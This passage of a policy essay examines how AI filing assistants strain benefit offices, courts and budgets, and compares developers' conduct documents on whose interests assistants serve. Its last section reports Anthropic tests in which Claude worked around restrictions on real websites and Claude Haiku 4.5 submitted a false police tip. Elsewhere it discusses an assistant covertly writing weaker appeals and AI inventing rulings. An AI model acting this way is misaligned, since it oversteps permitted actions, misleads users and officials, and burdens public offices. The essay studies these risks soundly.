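Automatic payment usually needs a legal basis as well as good data. Portugal wrote it into the 2016 budget law, and the energy directorate, DGEG, draws up the list of recipients from suppliers' customer data, according to its *Energy Consumer Protection Policies*. In Britain, the regulations behind the Warm Home Discount, a £150 rebate on electricity bills, were due to expire in March 2026, so ministers had to bring new ones to Parliament to keep the automatic rebates going, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary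 records.

The eligibility rules also have to be ones that existing records can be used to check. To get the Warm Home Discount for the winter of 2025–26, a person had to be named on the energy bill of a participating supplier on 24 August 2025. According to *Continuing the Warm Home Discount scheme consultation document*, the government sets this date close to the data matching so that few households' circumstances change in between. Someone whose landlord deals with the supplier doesn't meet this condition, however poor they are. In *Warm Home Discount extended across GB through to winter 2030/31*, the End Fuel Poverty Coalition complains that the scheme leaves out residents of park homes and people on private energy networks, and asks for a clear way to apply.

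Other records have different gaps. A scheme that relied on tax returns would miss most of the eligible Americans who don't get the Earned Income Tax Credit, because they don't file returns. Some automatic payments also depend on a benefit that people had to apply for. Scotland pays its Winter Heating Payment automatically to people on certain low-income benefits, according to the Scottish Government's *Take-up Rates of Scottish Benefits* (2025), so anyone put off by the form for those benefits misses the heating payment too.

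Matching people against imperfect records can still do better than reading every application. Suppose that in the programme with 400 possible applicants, matching costs 1 per person, finds 80 of the 100 needy people and wrongly includes 15 of the others. The result is +3,000, compared with +2,560 or less when assistants lead everyone to apply and the office checks them all. A separate application route for the other 20 needy people would add 1,000 after the cost of serving them. But if the remaining 285 people applied too, checking all 305 applications would cost 1,525.

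### Making applications cheaper to check

Many services can't work from records alone. No database shows how badly a back injury limits someone's work, or who is right in a dispute with a landlord. An office that has to read applications can make them easier to read. A form with short fields keeps out 4,000-page letters, and a computer can compare the answers with existing records. Schmitz and colleagues note that standard data formats let some cases go through without staff work. A digital identity system also saves the office from confirming who each applicant is, and Denmark, Estonia, Singapore and South Korea already have mandatory ones.

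Short fields suit ordinary cases better than unusual ones. Someone whose income comes from three irregular jobs may need space to explain it, so the office would have to provide a text box, preferably with a length limit, or a person to call.

In 13 of the 84 cases in the dataset (15 percent), governments responded to the surge by redesigning a service, but only in small ways. South Korea, for instance, introduced a service to verify case numbers. Such a tool could save a lot of work elsewhere. In a Dutch lawsuit described by TNO, the municipality and the court both spent a great deal of time refuting arguments based on nonexistent sources. Larger reforms often require new laws and cooperation between agencies, and Schmitz and colleagues warn that they can take years, too long to help once a surge has begun.

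Offices can also reduce appeals by making fewer mistakes. In Germany, the jobcentres' own mistakes caused about half of successful objections. An office's mistakes become more expensive with AI assistants, because more of the people it wrongly refuses will appeal.

Suppose an office wrongly refuses 2,000 claims a year and each appeal costs it £200. Before AI assistants, 6 percent of the wrongly refused people appeal, so halving the number of wrong refusals would prevent 60 appeals and save £12,000. If assistants raise that appeal rate to 60 percent, the same improvement would prevent 600 appeals and save £120,000. The office would also pay 400 people who would not have appealed even with an assistant, which is good for them but adds to the benefits bill.

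### Letting software sort and decide

Governments introduced AI tools in response to the surge in 21 of the 84 cases (25 percent). British councils have used them to analyse the sentiment of comments on local plans, and Brazil has used them to detect fake medical certificates. Most of these tools handle a single step, though some countries already let AI deal with routine cases on its own. The US government uses AI much more widely. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites an official inventory of 3,611 uses in federal agencies, 445 of them "high-impact".

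These counts show how common the tools are, not how often they are wrong. Schmitz and colleagues write that AI agents are still difficult to evaluate on government tasks. AI can also add to an office's work. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* reports that lawyers who draft bills in the US House of Representatives say they now spend longer cleaning up AI-written text from members' staff than they would writing from scratch.

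An office that tests such a tool needs separate error rates for valid and invalid claims. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 claims are valid. A tool that approves everything is right 90 percent of the time but stops no invalid claims. A tool that gets 5 percent of each group wrong is right 95 percent of the time but denies money to 450 people who are entitled to it.

Applicants may also learn to exploit the software's mistakes. If an invalid claim has a 5 percent chance of approval and each attempt is independent, someone who submits ten slightly different versions has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one through. A human official might make just as many mistakes, but would probably notice the repetition. An office that automates approvals therefore needs to link each person's claims and limit how often they can resubmit.

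The law often prevents governments from automating decisions, as Schmitz and colleagues point out, and some countries give people a right to an explanation. In others, it is unclear what is legal, which may discourage offices from preparing. One possible compromise is to let software approve straightforward benefit claims and leave every refusal to staff, similar to the US rule for private Medicaid plans, under which only a qualified person may deny care. This would protect people from wrongful automatic refusals, but it would save little work if most of the additional claims are weak.

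Caputo proposes that American courts should defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI. An agency would keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to follow the same formal procedure as for any other rule change. Since one audit can cover thousands of decisions, Caputo expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the number of cases. But an audit that finds a 2 percent error rate doesn't show whether a particular refusal was one of the errors, so people would still need a way to appeal.

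### One answer for many people

How much harm a surge does depends partly on who benefits from each request. mySociety distinguishes between private, collective and zero-sum requests. A benefit claim is private because it helps almost no one but the claimant. A pothole report is collective because everyone who uses the road gains from the repair. A planning dispute is zero-sum because one side can win only if the other loses.

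When requests become easier to make, publishing the replies can partly limit how much their number grows. mySociety runs WhatDoTheyKnow, a website where people send freedom of information requests and anyone can read the replies. If one person finds out how much a council spent on a bridge, the next person who wants the figure can look it up instead of asking the council again.

This works only when several people want the same information. Most requests to Australia's federal government, for example, are for personal information, which officials can't publish. But some private requests share a common cause. If a hundred people complain because an office misread a rule, correcting the mistake could settle all their cases. mySociety recommends a stronger ombudsman who can deal with such problems for everyone, and better statistics on what people ask for, so that officials can spot these problems.

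Zero-sum requests tend to escalate. If AI helps one side in a planning dispute send 500 objections, the other side has reason to send 500 letters of support, and the council has to read 1,000 documents to make the same decision. RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new democratic tools, describes a dispute in Sydney over a car park used by a go-kart track. The track's operators appealed for support on social media, and people used AI to help write 3,682 submissions, almost all in the track's favour. The city's previous record was 800. The operators boasted that the 345,000 words would take council staff 45 days to read. The submissions averaged only about 94 words, so a length limit would have made little difference.

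mySociety sees a warning sign wherever an institution treats the number of messages as a measure of how strongly people feel. It would replace adversarial planning with a more collaborative process, but it doesn't explain in detail how that would work. RadicalxChange suggests software that groups people by their opinions and looks for positions with support from several groups. Ten thousand letters that say the same thing would then count as one view.

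But AI can write ten thousand different letters as easily as ten thousand similar ones. RadicalxChange relies on checking where messages come from to catch invented supporters, so its method also needs a way to verify identity. The software also cannot remove the conflict, since the council must still decide who gets the car park.

### What higher take-up does to a budget

Even an office that handles every claim quickly and correctly may not have the money to pay them all. Suppose 1 million people are entitled to £1,000 each and 70 percent of them claim it. If take-up rises to 95 percent, spending rises by 36 percent, from £700 million to £950 million, with no change in the rules. The government can then raise the budget, cut the payment or narrow eligibility.

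| | People entitled | People paid | Payment each | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 70% take-up | 1,000,000 | 700,000 | £1,000 | £700 million |
| 95% take-up, larger budget | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | £1,000 | £950 million |
| 95% take-up, smaller payment | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | £737 | £700 million |
| 95% take-up, narrower eligibility | 737,000 | 700,000 | £1,000 | £700 million |

If the government cuts the payment, each of the 700,000 existing recipients loses £263 to pay for the 250,000 newcomers. Whether this improves targeting depends on how needy the newcomers are. In the American food stamp experiment, newcomers were less needy than existing recipients, but people who had been too ill to fill in a form could be needier. If the government narrows eligibility instead, it pays the same number of people as before but can choose them by income or age rather than by their ability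 to complete the paperwork.

*Missing Out 2025* (Ghelani, Godoy and Hession, 2025) estimates that more than 7 million households in Britain would miss out on a total of £24.1 billion in 2025–26. That is about 7.5 percent of the £322.6 billion that, according to the DWP's *Guidance and methodology* (updated in April 2026), the government expected to spend on social security in Great Britain.

However, the estimate includes discounts on water and broadband, which companies give to poorer customers. The researchers also work for Policy in Practice, a company that provides software for finding unclaimed benefits and so gains from attention to the problem. The largest part of the estimate is unclaimed Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, and there is no official figure to compare it with. In the 2023–24 edition of its *Income-related benefits* statistics, the government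 said it was unable to estimate the benefit's take-up.

### When a saving depends on people not claiming

A recent British reform shows how a budget can come to rely on low take-up. In July 2024 the government announced that it would stop the winter fuel payment, usually £200 to £300 a year, for most pensioners in England and Wales. Only those on Pension Credit, which tops up low incomes, or certain other benefits would still get it. But a UK parliamentary committee found that take-up of Pension Credit had been stuck at around two-thirds for about ten years. Up to 910,000 eligible families went without it in 2023–24, missing an average of about £2,600 each, according to IFA Magazine's *Call for stronger pension awareness as almost a million retirees miss out*.

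In Parallel Parliament's *Winter Fuel Payment* (2025), a minister explained that the government expected to save about £1.3 billion in the first winter, assuming that Pension Credit take-up rose by five percentage points. An earlier answer in Parallel Parliament's *Pension Credit* (2024) described the assumed take-up as matching the highest level the benefit had ever reached. Even at that level, a large share of eligible people would not receive the money.

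In LCP's *Surge in pension credit take-up could slash savings from Winter Fuel Payment* (2024), the former pensions minister Steve Webb starts from an official estimate that 800,000 people were missing out on Pension Credit. If a quarter of them claimed, the government would pay £440 million more in Pension Credit and £50 million more in winter fuel payments. That would cancel more than a third of the £1.4 billion the government then expected to save on winter fuel payments, although its figure already allowed for some of these claims. By the same arithmetic, full take-up would have cost nearly £2 billion, more than the whole saving.

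Claims did increase, by 44 percent in the year after the announcement compared with the year before, but refusals rose by 88 percent to 163,500, an increase of about 77,000, according to Vahey (2025), in *Pension credit claims stabilise after government U-turn on winter fuel payments*. The backlog peaked at 85,600 claims in December. The parliamentary committee estimates that the campaign to raise take-up led to 60,000 additional awards, so more of the extra claims seem to have failed than succeeded. The form had not become any easier, but people had more to gain by filling it in, and a publicity campaign urged them to try.

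In June 2025 the government changed course, and it now pays pensioners the winter fuel payment automatically and recovers it through the tax system from those with a taxable income above £35,000, as the DWP's *Pension Credit applications and awards* (2025) explains. Tax records, rather than Pension Credit claims, now mostly determine who keeps the payment. Poor pensioners who never claim Pension Credit keep it, but so do fairly comfortable ones with £30,000 a year. The BBC's *The winter fuel payment U-turn in numbers* reports that the expected saving fell from £1.5 billion a year to £450 million, and that new Pension Credit claims could use up about half of what remained.

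### Should the limits be open or hidden?

While cutting the winter fuel payment, the government wrote to 12 million pensioners about the change and Pension Credit. But its saving depended on many eligible people still not claiming, a contradiction that Helen Whately, the opposition's pensions spokesperson, pointed out in the debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025). The government's official advisers on social security had asked what the reform would cost at different levels of take-up. When Lord Davies of Brixton repeated their question in November 2024, the minister replied that official forecasters had certified one costing that assumed no rise in take-up and another that assumed a five-point rise, and that people could work out the figures in between, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Advisory Committee* (2024). That range stopped well short of full take-up, where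 the cost would have been highest.

Supporters of open limits can argue that Parliament should decide who goes without. If a law limits a benefit to people with incomes below £12,000, voters can see the limit and object to it, and someone who earns £12,100 knows why they were refused. A difficult form excludes people without such a decision. They get no refusal letter, so they have nothing to appeal against, and ministers can say that the benefit is available to everyone who qualifies. TNO makes the related point that governments are supposed to treat citizens equally but design services expecting that some of those entitled won't use them.

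The case for leaving a hidden limit alone is more practical. A parliament may be willing to spend £700 million on a benefit of £1,000, but not the £950 million it would cost if everyone eligible claimed. If they all do claim, it may cut the payment to £737, and a family that relies on the full amount will be worse off because other people found the form easier. An unclaimed entitlement can also be a kind of insurance. A pensioner who manages without Pension Credit this year can still claim it after an expensive illness, but may not be able to if Parliament has narrowed the rules to save money.

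This argument is strongest when most people who don't claim can manage without the money, and weakest when most are ill, confused or unaware that the benefit exists. The evidence on hassle suggests that non-claimants usually include both groups. The insurance is also worth little to someone who can't fill in the form when they most need the money.

AI assistants make it harder to rely on application hassle as a hidden limit on benefit spending, because the government doesn't control how quickly people start using the assistants. If take-up jumps in the middle of a budget year, ministers may have to cut payments quickly, with less debate than if they had set the limit openly. They could reduce this risk by publishing the cost of each benefit at, say, 70, 85 and 95 percent take-up before Parliament votes on it. This would probably make some benefits smaller, but lawmakers would know how much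 they could cost.

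## Whose interests should an AI assistant serve when it files for a user?

Governments can't control how quickly people start using AI assistants, but the companies that build them strongly influence how the assistants behave. A company can train its assistant to offer to appeal every refusal, or to explain first that most appeals of that kind fail. An AI system's alignment target is the standard of conduct its developer trains it to meet, including whose interests it serves and within what limits.

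When a friend who is good with paperwork writes one appeal, hardly anybody else notices. But suppose 10 million people a year show a refusal letter to the same AI model. If the model offers to write an appeal and one in ten accepts, offices receive a million appeals. If the developer retrains the model to mention the odds of success first, and one in twenty accepts, they receive half a million. A few people at the company would have changed the workload of every office involved, perhaps without thinking about the offices.

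Anthropic trains its Claude models with *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how they should behave. In it, the company asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because Claude's replies are "more like policies than individual choices".

### Four possible answers

One answer is that the assistant should do whatever the user wants within the law. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, came close to this. OpenAI called the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers" and wanted it to honour users' requests unless they conflicted with instructions from OpenAI or an app's developer. The rules that nobody could override mostly covered catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law.

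A good argument for this position is that the office has staff, lawyers and the power to say no, while the applicant often has nobody. If too many people apply, a government can change the rules in public, whereas a software company has no mandate to do so. However, the law is a weak limit, because nearly all the applications that flood an office are legal. Lawmakers seldom banned weak or repetitive applications when such applications took so much effort to write.

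A second answer is that the assistant should serve the user but also weigh harm to other people. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. It lists factors for Claude to consider, including how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether Claude causes it directly or only helps someone who does.

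By these standards, a single weak appeal does almost no harm. Suppose an office has 100 officials and the appeal takes one of them an hour. Everyone behind it in the queue then waits about 36 seconds longer, which none of them would notice. But if 10,000 people are behind it, the appeal adds 100 hours of waiting in total. An assistant that weighs harm one conversation at a time will tend to overlook harm spread so thinly.

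The third answer avoids this by asking which rule would work if every user's assistant followed it. Shahidi and colleagues point out that using an agent can be rational for each person yet leave the group worse off. Anthropic's exercise with 1,000 users is a step towards such a rule, but the company mainly applies it to requests that a few of the senders might misuse. An office can be overloaded by 1,000 applicants even if all of them are honest.

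It is hard to say what the rule should be. In the earlier example of a £1,000 award, filing takes the user £2 of effort and the office spends £80 on reading the claim. The user gains from filing if the chance of success is above 0.2 percent. If a correct award is worth its full value to society, the expected benefit exceeds the combined cost of £82 only when the chance is above 8.2 percent. An assistant that refused to file below that line would discriminate against small claims, as the British tribunal fees did, because the same calculation would require an 82 percent chance for an award of £100. A better rule would require things that burden an honest user very little, such as filing once per dispute and leaving out padding.

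Finally, the assistant could support the purpose of the institution it files with. Claude's constitution includes the rule of law and justice systems among the values Claude should weigh. It also says Claude should avoid damaging the structures that help a society make decisions and govern itself. Its two examples of such damage are illegitimate concentrations of power and the loss of people's ability to think for themselves. Leaving a court too busy to hear cases seems to belong in the same category.

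An institution's interests may differ from its purpose. A health insurer exists to pay covered claims but makes more money when people give up on them. An assistant that protected the British government's winter fuel savings by discouraging Pension Credit claims would have enforced a limit that Parliament never voted for. The view that an assistant should support an institution's purpose is reasonable only if "purpose" means what the law says the institution is for. Supporting that purpose usually means helping entitled people apply.

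### What the developers have published

OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to the second position. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised its Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care includes attending to the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

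A longer queue is a foreseeable consequence of mass filing, so these values could justify some restraint. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the company warns against a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice as a decision. This suggests that when an appeal is weak, the assistant should warn the user and then let them choose.

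OpenAI also now lets users explicitly override its rule on controlling and communicating side effects (unintended effects of what the model does), which they could not do before. If an office's extra workload counts as a side effect, a user could now tell the assistant to ignore it. Mowshowitz regrets the rule change, though he reports that it may make no practical difference. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so the model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases.

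Anthropic gives more direct guidance on how Claude should treat the other party when it negotiates for a user. Claude should be honest and considerate towards them without representing their interests. An official who reads an appeal is in a similar position, so Claude has no duty to argue the office's case, but it shouldn't lie to the office.

This is less clear when Claude only drafts a letter. Anthropic's honesty rules cover Claude's own assertions, and an appeal in the user's name is the user's statement. Whether Claude may help with a misleading letter therefore depends on its rules about harm. Anthropic doesn't treat one-sided writing as a lie if the user asked for it, so Claude can write a persuasive appeal without believing it should succeed.

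Whose interests come first also depends on who set up the assistant. An insurer can build its own service on a model from either company, and the insurer's instructions then generally take priority over the patient's. Anthropic forbids such businesses from using deceptive tactics that could harm users, but lets them restrict what Claude discusses. The same model could therefore write a patient's appeal in one conversation and help the insurer answer it in another.

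Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). If an office banned automated filing, an assistant that met this standard would leave the form unfinished. That would make the office's rules more effective, whether or not they were fair. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

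None of these provisions settles how weak a claim must be before an assistant should decline to file it, or how many filings are too many. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, also points out that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the behaviour it describes as intended.

### Five test cases

The table shows what each position seems to imply in five situations.

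| Case | Serve the user within the law | Weigh harm to others | Follow a rule for all assistants | Support the institution's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disabled person claims a benefit she is entitled to | File | File | File | File |
| A user has a 2% chance of success | File | Warn, then usually file | File if such claims are worth hearing | File if the office exists to settle doubtful cases |
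| A resident wants fifty speculative planning objections | Write all fifty | Suggest one good letter | Write one | Write one |
| A form asks applicants to confirm that they wrote it themselves | Refuse if a false declaration is illegal | Refuse if others would lose by it | Leave the writing to the user | Leave the writing to the user if the rule has a good reason |
| A user wants invented evidence | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

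The disabled claimant is an easy case once she has asked for help, but an assistant might also notice that she qualifies for a benefit while she is asking about something else. Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want, but holds it to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do. An assistant easily meets that standard when it tells someone about a benefit she probably qualifies for. Suggesting a tax appeal that is unlikely to succeed to a user who hadn't thought of one is harder to justify, particularly if the assistant makes the same suggestion to everybody.

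The positions differ most over people with a 2 percent chance of qualifying. If 1,000 of them claim £1,000 each, the office spends £80,000 on reading the claims and pays 20 people a total of £20,000. That is a poor use of the office's time, but those 20 people were entitled to the money. For a deportation order or a life-saving treatment, a 2 percent chance may be well worth a hearing.

The assistant's estimate may also be wrong. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 have a 50 percent chance but described their situations so badly that the assistant couldn't tell. If it refused to file for any of the 1,000, 68 people would lose an award instead of 20. Most of them would be people who explain themselves poorly, a group the old forms also often kept out.

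If the resident wants the fifty objections to come from invented neighbours, the request is deceptive, and the assistant should refuse it under every position. If all fifty carry his own name, they may be legal but achieve little, because the building's supporters can each send fifty letters too. He wants to stop the building, and one letter with the best planning argument would probably serve him better, unless the council merely counts letters.

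On the form with the declaration, the assistant can still explain the questions, interview the user about what to include, and comment on the user's own draft, without writing the answers. If an agent wrote the text and ticked the box in the user's browser, it would be hard to argue that only the user had made a false statement. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to almost never deceive anyone it deals with. If a disability prevents the user from writing the answers, the assistant could help them ask the office for an exception, which is better than abandoning them or helping them lie.

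All four positions rule out forged evidence, but an honest user with an honest assistant may then lose a place to a rival whose assistant exaggerates. Zvi observes that people already have to tell various lies to get through the medical system, and worries about those who will have AI lie for them on a large scale. An assistant can also invent a court ruling by mistake. This misleads its own user first, so even a developer that cared only about users would have reason to prevent it.

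### What lawyers and tax preparers owe the other side

People have long hired others to file for them, and the law gives those representatives some duties to the institutions they file with. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, a lawyer may not bring a frivolous case. The lawyer needs only some basis in law and fact. A case isn't frivolous merely because the lawyer expects to lose it, so a claim with a 2 percent chance of winning could be allowed. Lawyers also may not offer evidence they know to be false.

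Rule 11 of the federal courts also requires whoever signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry first. By signing, they certify that the factual claims have support, or probably will after further investigation, and that the filing isn't meant to harass anyone or needlessly raise costs. The rule applies to people without lawyers too, so someone who signs an AI-written complaint is already responsible for checking it.

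US tax preparers face a stricter test. A preparer can incur a penalty for taking a position on a return without substantial legal authority. If the return discloses the position, a "reasonable basis" is generally enough, though that is still a significantly higher standard than not being frivolous. Tax advisers often equate a reasonable basis with about a 20 percent chance of success, so the 2 percent claim would not meet that standard.

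Tax preparers may generally rely on what clients tell them, but they must ask questions if the information looks wrong or incomplete. For the Earned Income Tax Credit, they must check further whether the client qualifies. Treasury rules forbid tax advisers to consider the chance that nobody will audit the return. If they discover an old mistake, they must tell the client about it and its consequences, but they don't have to report it to the tax authority.

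One reason for the difference may be that a court hears from both sides, while a tax authority accepts most returns without examining them closely. If so, an assistant should check facts most carefully when it files with an office that approves claims automatically. It should also judge a claim by its merits, not by the chance that a false statement will go undetected.

The comparison with human representatives has limits. A client wrongly turned away by one lawyer can try another, but an AI model's mistaken refusal may affect millions of people. This is a reason to give assistants less discretion to refuse than lawyers have. A court can also punish a lawyer, but Shahidi and colleagues write that it remains contested whether the person who relies on an AI agent or the company behind it should pay for harm the agent causes. The European Union has extended its product liability rules to software,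 which may put more of that responsibility on the companies.

### Would a restrained assistant betray its user?

An assistant that secretly rationed its help would be worse than the forms it replaced, because someone who gives up on a long form at least knows they gave up. Suppose 1,000 users each have a 60 percent chance of winning with a good appeal, but the assistant deliberately writes weaker ones to discourage appeals, which lowers the chance to 45 percent. About 150 people then lose money they would have won, and they all believe the assistant did its best. The only users likely to discover the problem are those who can pay for a lawyer or a second assistant.

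Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is not helping, like a "transparent conscientious objector". They don't require it to give its reasons, but a user with an appeal deadline needs to know enough to find help elsewhere. They also advise raising concerns before starting a task instead of abandoning it halfway, which matters a great deal if the deadline is two days away.

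An assistant can reduce the strain on offices without working against its user by honestly estimating the user's odds of success, which corrects overconfidence. Accurate estimates would not always reduce the number of filings. Few patients appeal when a Medicare Advantage plan refuses treatment, although most appeals succeed, so knowing the odds would probably lead more people to appeal.

Telling applicants their real odds also won't deter those with little to lose, such as someone with a 2 percent chance of winning £1,000 for effort they value at £2. If an office can't handle such claims, it will need its own rules to limit them.

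An assistant helps both the claimant and the office when it checks facts and keeps the filing short. If it asks for a missing medical record before it files, the claimant is more likely to win and the office doesn't have to write back. If a shorter claim costs the office £40 to read instead of £80, a £1,000 claim becomes worth hearing at a 4.2 percent chance of success instead of 8.2 percent. But a shorter claim can omit something important, so the user should see what the assistant has left out.

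### Competition between providers

A developer that restricts its assistant to spare overloaded offices may lose customers without helping the offices much. Suppose four companies each have a quarter of the market, and a million users each want to file one weak claim. If one company's assistant declines to file them and 80 percent of the affected users switch to a rival, the company loses 200,000 users, while offices receive only 50,000 fewer claims. OpenAI relied on similar reasoning in its 2025 Spec when it gave broad latitude to businesses that build on its models. It expected those that imposed overly restrictive rules on users to be less competitive.

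Competition is less of a threat to habits that users value, such as telling them their odds and citing only real court rulings, because a company can advertise these. It is more of a threat to declining weak claims for the sake of other applicants in the queue, because the user gets almost none of the benefit. Making that restraint last would probably take a law or an agreement among developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both let anyone copy their conduct documents freely, so a rival could adopt the same wording, but nothing obliges it to.

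How a provider makes money also affects whose interests its assistant serves. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that users bring and agents that a platform supplies, which they call "bowling-shoe" agents. A benefits office's assistant could already have access to a claimant's records and be easier to use. But a platform's agent may steer people towards what suits the platform, and an insurer would have an obvious reason to keep its assistant from suggesting an appeal. A user's own agent should be more likely to act in the user's interest, though platforms may restrict its access.

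Shahidi and colleagues also think advertising may fund some free agents. A claims firm that takes a share of each award would gain from every extra claim, so it might pay to have an assistant recommend its services. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that the company intends to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue. Users would find it hard to check whether any provider kept such a promise.

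### Filings that nobody requested

An assistant can also send something to an office when no user wants it to. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during the company's tests and internal work. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

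In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*).

These incidents happened inside a company that was testing its models, so they are weak evidence of how often assistants file things for ordinary users without permission. But they do show that models don't always follow a published standard. A rule in OpenAI's new Spec would apply to a similar case. Under it, OpenAI's models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test or a simulation. Mowshowitz thinks the rule should cover all effects.

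Most ways of restoring friction would do little to prevent filings that nobody decided to make. A fee or an honest estimate of the odds can influence only a person who is deciding whether to apply.
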